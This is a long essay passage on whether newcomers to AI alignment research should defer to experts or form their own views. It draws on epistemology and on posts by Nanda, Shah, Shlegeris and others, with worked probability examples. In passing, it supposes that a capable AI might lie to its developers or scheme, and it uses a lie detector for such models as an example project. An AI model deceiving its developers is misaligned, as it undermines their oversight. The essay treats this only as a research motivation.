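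Zagzebski imagines a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. She says the patient can stop treating the doctor as an authority. Lackey replies that the advice looks absurd only in light of other things the patient knows, so the patient must be weighing it against them. Defenders of replacement can answer that the patient may use reasons from outside medicine, such as that other doctors disagree or that the advice contradicts itself.

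Alignment experts nearly always disagree with one another, so it's hard to see how a newcomer could replace their own reasons with expert opinion. If Soares's opinion and Christiano's both replace the newcomer's reasons, the newcomer has nothing left with which to choose between them. Lackey prefers to treat experts as advisors, like the expert witnesses whom both sides call in a trial. Jurors weigh each witness's testimony along with the rest of the evidence, and a second witness who disagrees gives them more evidence to consider.

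Replacement also leaves people badly placed if they later lose faith in the authority because, as Lackey points out, they will have had no reason to look for other evidence. A researcher who joined an organisation entirely on trust, and then came to doubt its leader, would have to start almost from the beginning.

Lackey has the better argument when a newcomer is choosing an agenda. Raz's argument is more convincing for narrow questions where one person clearly knows more, such as which experiment a new research assistant should run first. An assistant who keeps overruling a good supervisor will probably make more mistakes. *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* similarly argues that people should not always add an authority's reasons to their own, nor always replace their own reasons with the authority's.

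### What a two-to-one vote is worth

If we treat experts' opinions as evidence, the simplest way to combine them is to count the experts on each side, as Shlegeris did with Yudkowsky and Soares on one side and Christiano on the other. How much should such a count change someone's mind?

Suppose that one of two agendas, A and B, is better, and that each seems equally likely to be the better one before anyone votes. Three judges vote independently, and each has a probability p of picking the better agenda. The first two pick A and the third picks B. If A is better, the chance of those votes is p × p × (1 − p). If B is better, it is (1 − p) × (1 − p) × p. The probability that A is better is then the first figure divided by the sum of the two:

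p²(1 − p) / [p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)²] = p

If each judge is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority in a two-to-one vote also has a 60 per cent chance of being right. The dissenting vote cancels one of the two majority votes, so the result is no more reliable than one judge's opinion.

Now suppose that the second judge always copies the first. The second vote then adds no information to the first. This leaves one independent vote on each side, and the chance that A is better goes back to 50 per cent.

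Suppose, more realistically, that the second judge copies the first half the time. Once the first judge has picked A, the second also picks A with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if A is better, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 if B is. The first and third votes cancel as before, so the probability that A is better is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7), or about 53 per cent.

| Second judge | Chance A is better after a 2–1 vote | Chance A is better after a 3–0 vote |
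| --- | --- | --- |
| Judges independently | 60% | 77% |
| Copies the first judge half the time | 53% | 72% |
| Always copies the first judge | 50% | 69% |

Colleagues' opinions can depend on each other even if nobody copies deliberately. Colleagues hear the same arguments, read each other's drafts, and may have joined because they already agreed. If an organisation hired only people who shared its founder's view, they would agree whether or not the founder was right, so their agreement would be worth as little as a copied vote. Nobody has measured how much Soares's opinion depended on Yudkowsky's, but unless it was fully independent, the count gave Shlegeris less than the 60 per cent in this example.

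Disagreement between colleagues is more informative than agreement. If the first two judges work together and disagree, the second clearly didn't copy the first. If an outsider then sides with one of them, the majority again has the full 60 per cent chance of being right.

The judges' abilities also matter. If the third judge is right 70 per cent of the time and the other two 60 per cent, then when those two outvote the third, they have only a 49 per cent chance of being right, even if all three vote independently. Someone who thought Christiano's judgment was slightly better than that of his two opponents could reasonably have ignored the count.

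Lewis describes the same problem with averages. Suppose Beatrice hears Adam's estimate of 80 per cent and moves hers from 40 to 60, but Adam doesn't move. Charlie also starts at 40, and averages 80, 60 and 40 to get 60. If he had used Beatrice's original 40, he would have got about 53. His average counts Adam's view one and a half times. A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* reported unpublished simulations of a crowd guessing a cow's weight one after another. The more each person relied on the average so far, the more slowly the crowd approached the right answer.

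Lewis suggests that people report the opinion they would hold on the evidence alone, and mostly keep to themselves the opinion that takes everyone else's views into account. A newcomer can ask researchers for the first kind of opinion, and ask who persuaded them. Even then, the count will often favor one agenda only slightly, perhaps 53 to 47. That is enough to decide between two otherwise equal jobs, but a modest difference in how well the newcomer would do them could easily outweigh it.

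### When the experts share an error

Averaging opinions cancels errors that point in different directions, but not an error that everyone shares. The people who have thought most about alignment may share one, because people who think the danger is slight mostly work on something else. Lewis has a similar worry about philosophers of religion, most of whom believe in God even though most philosophers are atheists. They know the arguments best, but Lewis discounts their opinion somewhat because believers are more likely to take up the subject.

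Lewis asks anyone who dismisses the experts as biased, "How are you better?" A newcomer who came to alignment through the same blogs and friends as everyone else probably has the same biases, and knows less. Even someone free of the bias may still be less reliable overall. Lewis also looked at people with a reputation for being right when the consensus is wrong, and thought they beat chance but were still wrong more often than not.

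This is a good reason not to replace the experts' view with one's own, but it doesn't justify being as confident as they are. If a newcomer has grounds to think that a whole field leans one way, the modest response is to correct for the lean and be less sure of the result. How people reached their opinions also matters. Support for an agenda is better evidence when it comes from someone who started out sceptical and was persuaded by studying it than from someone who joined the field because of it.

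### Choosing whom to count

To defer to experts, a newcomer must first use their own judgment to decide who the experts are and how much each one knows. Lewis credits this objection to Eric Drexler, and compares deference to using scientific instruments. People had to trust their eyes to build the first instruments, but they now learn far more from instruments than they could from their eyes, and sometimes use them to correct what they see. Similarly, a few rough judgments about people can lead to better ones. Hardwig adds that a layperson can ask experts to rank other experts, though this only extends the layperson's dependence.

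That works well for choosing a cardiologist, because the patient knows which kind of doctor to ask for. Lewis gives a harder case, in which someone in the early 1940s wants to know whether explosives many orders of magnitude more powerful are coming. He supposes that experts on explosives would mostly have said no, and physicists working on the atomic bomb would have said yes. To choose between them, one has to realise that the question is really about physics.

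Alignment has the same difficulty. Whether a newcomer should ask machine learning engineers or theorists depends partly on how closely dangerous systems will resemble current ones, so picking either group already means taking a side on that question.

Lewis accepts that in such cases deference starts to resemble judging the question directly, and that past some point it becomes unreliable, but he thinks it can still save time. One can ask whether people from one group changed their minds after talking to the other, or what a third party did after hearing both. The American and German governments, for example, both took the physicists seriously enough to act. A newcomer could similarly look for researchers who have worked on two rival agendas and find out which one they stayed with. If none of this helps, Lewis offers only "a counsel of despair", since an amateur is unlikely to succeed in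 a field too confused for its experts.

### Counting only one's own community

Buck Shlegeris wrote in *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models* (2020) that effective altruists generally have better opinions the longer they have been in the movement, and that deferring to the more experienced ones is often healthy. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied that this isn't true where the movement is systematically wrong. If AI risk is not a serious problem, people's opinions about it get worse the longer they stay, and nobody in the movement notices because they all share the mistake.

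Shlegeris answered that he had meant on average, and asked whether the correlation mattered. Ngo thought it did. He found it odd to discuss deference but consider only other effective altruists, as though the movement's experts and people with good opinions were the same group.

Another commenter, Linch, wondered whether the movement should accept this risk. Investors who back many start-ups don't mind if one rests on a mistaken idea. Perhaps the world can treat social movements the same way, and each should do its best under its own assumptions. Ngo replied that a start-up with a bad idea eventually runs out of money, but a movement with a bad idea can go on absorbing people and donations. This is especially worrying for alignment, because it may take years to recognize that an agenda has failed.

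David Manheim suggested seeking outside opinions even if they are slightly less reliable on average. A simple vote calculation supports him. Suppose a judge who is right 60 per cent of the time has picked agenda A. If an equally reliable colleague who copies the first judge half the time agrees, the chance that A is better rises to 63 per cent. If an independent outsider who is right only 55 per cent of the time agrees instead, it rises to 65 per cent.

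Lewis would agree with Ngo on this. He complained that effective altruists and rationalists praise independent thinking but agree far too readily with a few of their own leaders. In his view, someone who defers only within the movement isn't being modest enough.

Outsiders still have to know something about the question, because someone who does no better than chance adds no information. Few people outside alignment can say whether an interpretability method will work on much stronger models. But Christiano and Soares disagree partly about questions that other fields have long studied. An economic historian may know nothing about neural networks and still be a good person to ask how suddenly growth has sped up in the past.

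## The case for forming one's own view

A newcomer who asks outside experts still has to work out what the experts' answers mean for Soares's agenda or Christiano's, which is hard for someone who knows only that the two men are clever and disagree. Many people in alignment therefore advise newcomers to form an inside view, though for different reasons. Some think people who reason for themselves reach more accurate conclusions. Others think this is mostly irrelevant, because a researcher can't do good work by relying on someone else's judgment.

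### Yudkowsky against modesty

Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) is a short book against epistemic modesty. In the first chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, he asks when people should think they can do something unusually well.

Yudkowsky thinks modesty makes people ignore evidence about themselves. Suppose a woman wants to know how reliable her judgment is. She has studied probability, practised making forecasts and corrected some bad habits. As Yudkowsky understands the modest rule, she may count only the fact that she thinks she reasons well. Cranks think that too, so she must assume she is about as reliable as the average person who thinks so. But under probability theory, she should use everything she knows. The chance that she is reliable may be low given only her good opinion of herself, but much higher given her study and practice as well.

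He tests the rule on sleep. Dreamers usually believe they are awake. Someone who sleeps eight hours a day, and may consider only their belief that they are awake, must put the chance that they are right at 16/24, or 67 per cent. A person eating breakfast has far better evidence than that, and doesn't lose that evidence because a dreamer would get the question wrong.

The usual objection is that a crank could say the same thing. Yudkowsky accepts this but doesn't think it matters much. Programmers say that nobody will ever invent a language in which it is hard to write bad code, and he thinks that a determined crank can similarly misuse any rule of reasoning.

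Lewis's version of modesty withstands part of this argument because it already requires people to use evidence about competence to find whoever is best placed to answer a question. The remaining issue is how much evidence people have about themselves. Someone who is awake has a great deal of evidence that they are awake. A newcomer to alignment has read some posts, perhaps taken a course, and has no record of picking good agendas, so they don't yet have most of the evidence that Yudkowsky's argument entitles them to count.

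He also describes how he came to defer to Anna Salamon, who later ran an organisation that teaches reasoning skills. They disagreed about how to teach people to ignore sunk costs (time or money they have spent and can't get back). He wanted to write a careful script for local discussion groups, while she wanted to find volunteers, improvise a lesson and see what happened. The script took a couple of months to write, and it failed miserably when an experienced group leader tried it. Afterwards he hesitated to disagree with her, especially when she had heard his reasons and still thought he was wrong.

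He argues that general rules about modesty would not have helped him, because two people who disagree have no majority and anyone going by reputation would have backed him. One commenter replied that since neither of them was an expert, they should have asked an experienced teacher. This is good advice, and newcomers to alignment can often follow it on narrow questions, but experienced researchers themselves disagree about which agenda to choose.

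Yudkowsky doesn't recommend trusting oneself as a general policy. In *Living in an Inadequate World* he tells two stories about doctors. He once feared that his girlfriend had brain damage because she was seeing lopsided blobs of colour, but it turned out to be her first migraine. In the other story, a dermatologist treated his dandruff as eczema. Eight years later he worked out from the internet that a fungus was the likely cause, and a stronger shampoo from Thailand cleared it up. He concluded that he shouldn't blindly trust either doctors or himself, and should check each time. A commenter defended the dermatologist, because doctors often treat the likeliest cause and count on the patient to come back if the treatment doesn't work. Unlike the dermatologist, Yudkowsky knew that the first treatment had failed when he looked for another cause.

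He thinks many people hear any claim to do better as a claim to higher status. When people in Europe asked why MIRI thought it could do better than academia, he explained that MIRI lived on donations, so its staff could spend years on a problem without constantly publishing. His listeners seemed to take this as a claim that MIRI outranked academia. The same confusion can discourage a newcomer, though someone can think Christiano is wrong about takeoff without thinking they are cleverer than he is.

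Yudkowsky also says that picking the right expert in an existing dispute takes far less work than adding something new to a healthy field, just as guessing which of four runners will win a 50-kilometre race takes less work than winning it. If he is right, a newcomer could reasonably side with Soares or Christiano long before they could do either man's research. He says he would take modesty very seriously if he saw modest people outperforming him. A commenter pointed out that avoiding mistakes is also a way of doing well, but it is much harder to see because people don't write about the bad projects they didn't start.

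### Truer beliefs or better research?

Nanda's *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* (2022) gives four reasons for having an inside view, though he doesn't find them all equally convincing. At the time, he was working on interpretability at the AI company Anthropic and had spent two years getting into the field.

| Reason | Nanda's opinion of it |
| --- | --- |
| Truer beliefs | Unconvinced. He can usually find people who are smarter and have thought for longer, and can average their opinions |
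| A healthier community | Real, but worth at most 5 per cent of his effort |
| Motivation | The most important for him, though people differ |
| Better research | Really important, but good research can still fail to make AI safer |

Someone who tries hard to find the truth alone benefits the community because they may notice an idea that better researchers have missed. They are also less likely to join a chain of people who each believe something because the others seem to. As for motivation, Nanda finds it very hard to work on something he doesn't believe in.

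Nanda's doubts about the first reason are strongest where experts broadly agree. He hasn't thought much about preventing engineered pandemics, and happily defers to Lewis. Deferring is harder in alignment, because nobody can carry out a project that averages Soares's and Christiano's opinions. Nanda raises this difficulty with an imaginary field of ten researchers who all disagree. His ranking of the reasons is a little puzzling. He puts motivation first, then "research quality = impact", then the community a long way behind. By impact he seems to mean the first reason, which would rank it equal to research quality even though it doesn't convince him.

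In a later advice post, Nanda repeated that people overrate inside views. Rohin Shah objected that a researcher's job is to add to what people know, which takes more than holding correct beliefs. He didn't claim that newcomers who think for themselves will be right more often, and he thought that question was mostly irrelevant.

In one thought experiment, Bob, who is new to alignment, asks an expert called Alice what to work on. She says robustness, meaning roughly that AI systems should keep working properly in unusual or hostile conditions. Alice has a detailed picture of how AI could go wrong and which solutions might help, but Bob hears only one word of it. If he starts a robustness project straight away, he will probably improve a kind of robustness that Alice didn't have in mind and that does nothing for alignment.

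Now suppose that Bob thinks it over and decides that impact regularization is more valuable. This is research on stopping AI systems from having large unintended effects on their surroundings. If Bob had to bet on who was right, he should probably bet on Alice. But he is choosing a project, and Shah gives him perhaps a 1 per cent chance of valuable progress on robustness and a 50 per cent chance on impact regularization. Bob should choose robustness only if

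0.01 × value of progress on robustness > 0.50 × value of progress on impact regularization

or, in other words, if progress on robustness is worth more than 50 times as much. Bob can believe Alice and still do more good by following his own idea.

Shah made up the percentages, and the argument depends heavily on the gap between them. If a few long talks with Alice raised Bob's chance of making progress on robustness to 10 per cent, that progress would need to be worth only five times as much. Shah also mentioned a third possibility, in which Bob carries out Alice's agenda with her as his mentor, and thought it would probably do more good than either of the others. So his case for an inside view is strongest for someone who will work alone.

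Nanda broadly agreed, and said he had undersold this reason. He had been writing partly for people in policy, operations and community building, whom others had also pressed to form inside views. Shah was surprised that these people faced that pressure, and would ask only that they understand the arguments well enough to answer new questions sensibly. He held independent researchers to a higher standard, and couldn't immediately think of anyone who had done great independent safety research without an inside view. Another commenter thought that copying respected people works for the parts of a problem they have already thought about, but fails when a researcher needs an idea nobody has had.

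### The decisions an adviser never hears about

A research project involves many decisions that are too small to ask anyone about. For example, an interpretability team building a lie detector for language models has to choose which models to test, whether missed lies matter more than false alarms, and whether an odd result is worth a week's work. A team member who expects the tool to help against a scheming AI will want to test it on models trained to hide things. Someone who has only heard that interpretability is promising may pick whichever test gives the cleanest graph, and a supervisor who meets with both of them every week might not notice the difference.

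The effects of small decisions compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project depends on 20 of them and one bad choice ruins it. A researcher who gets each right 95 per cent of the time has about a 36 per cent chance of success (0.95²⁰), while one who gets each right 80 per cent of the time has about a 1 per cent chance (0.8²⁰). If a supervisor makes half of the second researcher's decisions as well as the first researcher would, the chance rises to about 6 per cent. Researchers can recover from most bad choices, so the real differences must be smaller. But someone could still choose the right agenda and get very little from it by making the small decisions badly.

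Nanda thinks this is why mentors matter so much. A newcomer can start forming an inside view by using a mentor's way of making such decisions, then gradually absorb it and add to it. At Anthropic, Nanda joined interpretability work led by Chris Olah, and one of his main priorities was learning how Olah thought about the subject.

All of this shows that researchers need to understand their own agenda in depth, but not that they need to have compared it with the others. As Nanda says, a pure mathematician also needs good research taste, and may never make anyone safer. Shah granted that newcomers could reasonably defer when choosing an area and then form an inside view of that area alone, although he thought a broader view would help them choose.

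A researcher advising another fellowship went further. He told the fellows to understand the whole chain of reasons for their work, up to a complete solution, and not to trust employers, mentors, colleagues or funders to do it for them. He said they should change topic if a step turns out to be wrong, which he thinks is easier in alignment than in most fields because people can catch up with a subfield fairly quickly. The possibility of a wrong step is a good reason for a broad view, since researchers who know only their own step can't notice that a later one has failed.

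### How people build a view

Newcomers mostly start by talking to researchers. Nanda asks researchers why, concretely, their work reduces the risk from AI, then summarises the answer in his own words and asks what he got wrong. Correcting a summary is easier for the researcher than teaching the subject from scratch, and Nanda soon notices what he hasn't understood because he finds it awkward to say things that confuse him. He also asks researchers where they disagree most with others in the field and why they aren't working on some rival idea. People who find it hard to summarise on the spot can write up the conversation and send it to the researcher for comments.

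It helps to find out first why a researcher chose their work. Some think it is the most important direction, while others chose it because they enjoy it or are good at it. Nanda treats a conversation with the second group as completely different from one with the first.

Nanda suggests a second method, which is to set a timer for an hour and write out the case for AI safety as the most important problem to work on. When people run out of things to say, he suggests they question whatever looks dubious and write down the best counterarguments. Someone choosing an agenda can do the same for its theory of change. In his advice post, Nanda also recommends splitting a large claim into smaller ones, then splitting those again. Shah thought this was a good way to measure an inside view, by how far a person gets before having to defer. He was less sure that beginners could build one this way, because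 their first attempts at splitting up the claim will be bad. Even experienced people do this differently, as he and Shlegeris do with the case for AI safety.

A newcomer can also learn to predict what a senior researcher would say, as Shlegeris did with Christiano. An essay from 2026 suggests reading one prolific researcher closely for about five hours a week, keeping a list of open questions, and then trying to predict how that person would answer something new and why. A newcomer can predict Christiano's answers without agreeing with them, and someone who can predict both Christiano and Soares can look for where their answers first diverge.

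People differ over how far to develop their own views before starting work. Nanda advises newcomers against shutting themselves away to think first. He took a year out after graduating and did three consecutive internships, one each on mathematical safety work, fairness and bias in machine learning, and interpretability. By the end he had several offers and chose Anthropic without being sure it was the best. His views became clearer on the job. Shah says he formed his by locking himself in his room for months to think, along with reading a lot and talking some with other junior students. He thinks that practical work teaches people about their specialism, but that they have to form an overall view of AI risk by thinking, because nobody can run experiments on AGI.

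### Minimal-trust investigations

Holden Karnofsky describes the most demanding method in *Minimal-trust investigations* (2021). He suspends his trust in other people and digs into a question until he can keep up with experts on that narrow point. This takes far more work than taking a class or carefully reading both sides, and he thinks the great majority of people have never done it.

His main example comes from the early years of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. The usual case for insecticide-treated bednets is that they cost a few dollars each and, in randomized studies, saved 5.6 lives a year for every 1,000 children protected. Karnofsky read the review behind that figure and many of the original studies. In some studies, staff visited homes daily or weekly to check that people were using the nets, which charities don't do now. The last study ended in 2001, and none had tested the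 long-lasting nets that charities were handing out. Malaria might have become rarer since then, or mosquitoes more resistant to the insecticide.

So he and his colleagues looked for current data, visited villages and questioned the charities. Some people told them that malaria fell wherever nets arrived, but in at least one case the figures behind this claim were estimates that assumed nets reduce malaria. He came to think that people used their nets properly 60 to 80 per cent of the time, about as often as in the original studies, and that the case for nets held up fairly well. He learned less from this investigation than from almost any other he has done, and most of the others left him with a lot more doubt.

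Karnofsky says 99 per cent of what he believes rests on trust of some form, and he doesn't expect anyone to investigate everything for themselves. He learns from his investigations what kinds of claim usually check out, and he also uses them to choose people to trust. He studies one small part of a subject in depth, looks for people who reason well about that part, and trusts them more on the rest. He admits that this can go wrong, because he may misunderstand the part he studied, or an excellent expert may never have looked into it.

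A newcomer to alignment could investigate part of an argument this way, though not a whole agenda. Christiano's case for smooth progress relies partly on economic history, and a patient reader can look into the growth figures but can't check whether AI will follow the same pattern. For AI itself, Karnofsky would like to reproduce an important experimental result by building his own model and seeing what happens when he changes things.

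### Seventy-five fellows

The 2026 essay is about people who have come some way into the field without forming a view. Its writer had one-to-one talks with roughly 75 fellows on five short research programmes in AI safety and governance. Some were career chats, some were about the fellows' research, and some were casual. The writer came away thinking that a large fraction of the researchers on such programmes can't do any of these:

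- explain in detail at least one way AI could cause a catastrophe
- imitate a leading alignment researcher well enough to predict their answers to new questions
- write out their own account of the danger and notice where they are confused or deferring

The writer blames how the programmes work. They last eight to twelve weeks, barely enough time for a project. Mentors usually want fellows to work on the mentor's own agenda, so a fellow who spends three weeks questioning that agenda isn't being a good mentee. Future employers can assess a paper more easily than a better understanding of the problem. It is also embarrassing to admit on a selective programme about AI catastrophe that you don't know why AI would be catastrophic.

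This is one person's impression. The writer gives no count and doesn't seem to have asked everyone the same questions. Most of the fellows worked on governance, so the writer is more confident that the argument applies to governance people than to technical researchers. The writer also admits that the typical confused fellow in the essay is partly a self-portrait. But if the most confused people are the least likely to say so, as the writer suspects, casual talks may have missed some of the confusion.

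The writer partly accepts the objection that fellows will come to understand the problem by doing research with good mentors, since a programme that produced 30 confused people and no papers would be worse than the present ones. The writer proposes only that each fellow should be able, by the end of the programme, to explain one route to catastrophe to an intelligent outsider.

A fellow could pass that test and still not know what to work on. One commenter gave a threat model in a few lines, saying that people will lose control if they build something that is smarter than any human, has its own goals, and is easy to copy. Their main recommendation was not to build it. A researcher who agreed with all of this would still have to choose between interpretability and abstract theory.

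### Years, anxiety and avoidance

A doctoral student takes several years to form an inside view of one research area. Nanda thinks the question of whether AGI could destroy humanity is much harder than most thesis topics, and after more than a year of full-time safety research he was still very confused. He suggests spending perhaps a tenth of one's working time on such large questions over the long run, and more before a major career decision.

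The advice to think for himself nearly drove Nanda out of the field. As a student, he took it to mean that he had to work out for himself whether AI safety was a real problem and which agenda was best, and that it was shameful to work on something because smart people endorsed it. He also thought he had to finish before he graduated. Many smart people disagreed about the agendas, so he reasoned that most of them had to be wrong and that he was supposed to do better than them in a few months. He became so anxious that he avoided the subject, and he had the option of a career in finance that he knew he would enjoy. Realising that he could try safety work for a year or two and still go back to finance helped. When Shah asked how many people have this kind of trouble, Nanda guessed 40 per cent, but he wasn't sure and knew that the people he had heard from weren't a representative sample.

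*How I failed to form views on AI safety* is by Ada, a data scientist with a master's degree in machine learning and five years' experience, who got stuck for longer. At first she said she didn't know enough to have an opinion, then that she wasn't talented enough for it to matter, and then that other risks seemed more likely. She noticed that those other risks were all in subjects she knew nothing about. Meanwhile, people around her were deferring to her. One friend took AI risk less seriously because Ada, who knew about AI, didn't seem to think it was important.

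She then read two well-known books on the subject, took an online course and went through many articles her friends had sent, but she still had no settled opinion. On the course she had started talking like someone already convinced, using the right slang and references, and she found that this stopped her from examining what she really thought. She was also afraid of the answer. If AI risk was serious, nearly everyone who had taught her about AI was wrong. If it wasn't, effective altruism had made a huge mistake, and she might have to leave the movement and lose some friends. When she asked her friends about this, they said they would still like her.

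Ada's is a single case, and she was asking whether AI risk matters at all, not which agenda to choose. But her experience shows that reading more doesn't always help, even for someone with relevant training, and that a person can become fluent in a subject without forming a view of it. She did learn enough to explain why it wasn't safe to assume that a very intelligent AI would naturally understand what people really meant, a claim taught in a course at her old university. The designer of the online course replied to her essay that she was probably unconvinced partly because she was applying unusually high standards.

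### Being confidently wrong

Someone who has spent months building an argument may trust it too much. Yudkowsky at least found out within a few months that his script didn't work. An alignment researcher with a mistaken theory of change may publish good papers for years before anything reveals the mistake.

Nanda thinks newcomers should get used to questioning senior people. He estimates that if they probe everything that might be wrong, they will find that the expert is right 90 per cent of the time, and learn something from it, and that the expert has missed something the other 10 per cent. This only works if newcomers can tell these cases apart, and Shah's advice to try very hard to make an expert's view work before rejecting it helps them do so.

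People can also avoid committing too much to a new opinion. Nanda expected that he could leave Anthropic within a few months if the work seemed useless or didn't suit him. He has done research that he no longer thinks was particularly useful, and he doesn't regard this as a disaster. He also doesn't think everyone should have to form an inside view. An engineer or research assistant can find someone smart whom they trust, explain their situation and do what that person thinks best. He thinks the main drawback is that they may find it harder to care about the work.

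## Combining deference with one's own judgment

Nanda tries hard to form his own views, but he defers a lot when making big decisions because he expects the combination to be more accurate. Many people in alignment probably do something similar, but it's easy to do badly. People lose track of which opinions they have borrowed, or they average several experts' views into a plan that none of those experts would recommend.

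### Marking the gaps

Buck Shlegeris first accepted the case for AI safety research because of a very short argument. It was that superintelligence would be a big deal and it wasn't clear how to pick a good goal for one, so trying to work that out might be valuable. He eventually noticed that this argument relied on three assumptions: that AI wouldn't become powerful gradually, that no other upheaval would come first, and that thinking ahead could do good. He later listed the last two among his cruxes. He thinks there are good answers to the objections to all three. He doesn't regret being convinced so quickly, but he does regret not realising that he had only the sketch of an argument.

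He compares this to using a proof assistant, a program such as Lean that checks mathematical proofs. In Lean, a mathematician can write "sorry" in place of a step, and the program treats that step as proved and checks the rest. A hard proof may start as a single "sorry". The mathematician splits it into three smaller claims, each with its own "sorry", and keeps splitting until real proofs have replaced them all.

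Shlegeris suggests that people treat their reasons for doing a job in the same way. One step might be "I believe this because Nick Bostrom says so" (Bostrom is a philosopher who writes about superintelligence). A person who writes this down can keep the same beliefs, but they now know more precisely what could change their mind.

Suppose a newcomer is thinking of spending two years on the lie detector for language models. Her argument might look like this:

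| Step | Why she accepts it | What would change her mind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A capable AI may lie to its developers | Her own argument: lying would help it reach many goals that they would otherwise block | A good reason to think that ordinary training removes such goals |
| The first dangerous AI will work much like a current language model | Sorry: most researchers she has asked think so | They change their minds, or a very different kind of system overtakes language models |
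| Researchers can repair the detector as models improve | Sorry: Christiano expects gradual progress | Christiano changes his mind, or the detector fails on a new model and nobody can fix it |
| Developers will use the detector | Sorry: a friend at an AI company says so | The company drops a similar safeguard to save money |

If she learns that the researchers she asked mostly got their opinion from Christiano, two of her three gaps depend on one man's judgment. She can also see which gaps matter for her decision. If her other option is Wentworth's agenda, developers would have to use its results too, so bad news from her friend makes both options look worse and may not change her choice. The second and third steps matter more because Wentworth's work depends on them much less.

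People who don't keep track of the gaps in their understanding may not notice when a counterargument they hear should change their minds. They may also repeat an argument where it isn't relevant, and look arrogant and careless when someone questions them. Shlegeris says he is particularly guilty of this. He once asked an AI safety researcher how their project would make powerful AI easier to align if it went as well as possible, and the researcher hadn't really thought about it.

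Marking a gap in one's reasoning doesn't supply the missing argument. *Dangers of deference* (2022) points out that people who adopt someone else's opinion don't get the detailed reasoning behind it, so they can't update it correctly on new evidence. If the newcomer hears evidence against gradual progress, she still has to ask Christiano about it or learn his argument herself, but she at least knows where to start because she marked the gap.

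A table like hers also makes the conclusion look more fragile than it is. Shlegeris says that outside mathematics he often prefers to weigh many separate arguments, so he may change his mind about one while his larger beliefs shift only slowly. If the third step fails, the newcomer may still want to join the project for the training.

Several people who commented on the essay doubted that researchers need a complete story. Jeff Kaufman pointed out that much of mathematics consists of playing with ideas that nobody yet understands well, and that the best route to safe AI might include many projects that look unpromising on their own. Max Daniel gave the example of squaring the circle, which means using only a ruler and compass to construct a square with the same area as a given circle. Mathematicians settled the question with modern number theory, about 2,000 years after people first asked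 it. If everyone working on it had needed a story about how their work would lead to the answer, they might have kept drawing circles and never developed the theory.

Shlegeris replied that Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem by noticing that a recent result might lead to a proof and then working on it for seven years. Daniel thought Wiles was an exception, and that the same strategy would have failed 50 years earlier, before others had developed the concepts he needed. Shlegeris also said he was asking for less than his critics supposed, since a researcher's story has to persuade only the researcher, and playing around with exciting ideas can be part of a good plan.

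In his experience, the people who do the best alignment work, such as Soares and Christiano, have a clear picture of how it is supposed to help. But those two researchers' pictures contradict each other, so a clear picture can be wrong about something important. Daniel described a more modest position that seems reasonable for a newcomer. Someone working on the transparency of machine learning systems might say that they can't yet show how it will help with alignment, but that they have thought about the risks and expect it to be useful in many scenarios. That leaves a large gap in the argument, but the researcher knows it's there. Daniel was much more pessimistic about someone who had merely seen transparency on a list of research topics.

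### Working fully on a view one doubts

A newcomer who has marked every gap may still think several agendas are equally likely to be right. Nanda imagines a field of ten researchers who all disagree, where he should give each a 10 per cent chance of being right. But he thinks he would get much more research done by picking one at random, fully adopting that person's views and working on their agenda, and that this would be better in expectation even if only one of the ten is right.

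If he splits his time equally, he certainly spends a tenth of it on the right agenda. If he picks one, he has a one in ten chance of spending all of it there. On average he spends the same amount of time on the right agenda either way, so the case for picking one depends on what concentrated time can achieve. Write f(x) for the value of spending a share x of his time on the right agenda. Picking one is better if

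0.1 × f(1) > f(0.1)

or, in other words, if full-time work on an agenda achieves more than ten times as much as working on it a tenth of the time. The next table assumes that full-time work on the right agenda is worth 100 and that work on the others is worth nothing.

| How value grows with time | A tenth of his time on each | All of it on one, picked at random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With the square of the time | 1 | 10 |
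| In proportion to the time | 10 | 10 |
| With the square root of the time | 32 | 10 |

Researchers probably do better to concentrate on one agenda, because it takes time to learn an agenda well enough to add to it. Suppose that one of ten agendas is right, that learning any of them takes six months, and that a researcher makes steady progress afterwards. A researcher who spends ten years on one agenda gets nine and a half productive years and has a one in ten chance of having picked the right one, which averages 0.95 productive years on the right agenda. Spending a year on each agenda gives only half a productive year on the right one. If learning an agenda takes a whole year, a researcher who switches every year makes no progress on any of them.

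In the first few weeks, a newcomer can learn a lot from one conversation about each of ten agendas, while further conversations with the same researcher may add little. So it makes sense to sample several agendas before committing to one, as Nanda did with his three internships. If one agenda looks more likely to be right than the others, the newcomer can choose it on that basis.

In *Rational Endorsement*, the philosopher Will Fleisher argues that working wholeheartedly on something that is probably wrong needn't be dishonest. He describes Ellie, an imaginary entomologist who studies a brightly coloured moth. Most of her colleagues think that the colours warn predators that the moth is toxic. A newer hypothesis is that the moths use them to signal to each other. Ellie thinks the warning theory is more likely, but she takes up the signalling theory because few people are working on it. She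 designs her research around it, defends it in print and sometimes asserts that it is true. Outside work, she admits that she doesn't believe it.

Fleisher calls Ellie's attitude "endorsement." People who endorse a theory treat it as a premise within their field, feel obliged to defend it, and don't drop it at the first sign of contrary evidence. They can't know that the theory is false, and they must be trying to help the field as a whole learn. But they can think it is probably false, which would be irrational if they claimed to believe it. Fleisher thinks research needs such people, because objections sometimes turn out to be misleading and a theory may need a stubborn defender to survive them.

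An alignment researcher could similarly endorse Soares's worldview at work but go by an average of several people's opinions when advising a friend on where to donate. But other people may not know whether they are hearing the worldview or the average. A newcomer who read Ellie's papers to tally how many experts believe the signalling theory would count her as a believer. Alignment researchers whose papers commit this firmly to one agenda should tell anyone who asks them for career advice how likely they really think it is to work.

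They should also be able to say what they would think without counting anyone else's opinion. Lewis wants people to report this view, which *Six Roles for Inclination* calls an inclination. In *Philosophy Without Belief*, Barnett similarly recommends that philosophers arrive at their views by setting aside the worry that other philosophers disagree.

*Six Roles for Inclination* also gives an example in which inclinations make a group more accurate. Five players answer logic problems by majority vote. Violet is right 90 per cent of the time and the other four are each right 75 per cent of the time, independently of one another. The team is right about 93 per cent of the time if they all vote for their own answers, and 90 per cent if they all copy Violet. With these figures, a single player who copies Violet makes no difference to the team's accuracy. But if two players copy her, she controls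 three of the five votes, so the team is only as accurate as she is. A player who sees Violet's answer may well believe it, but the team still benefits if at least three of the other four vote as though they hadn't seen it.

### Taking advice instead of probabilities

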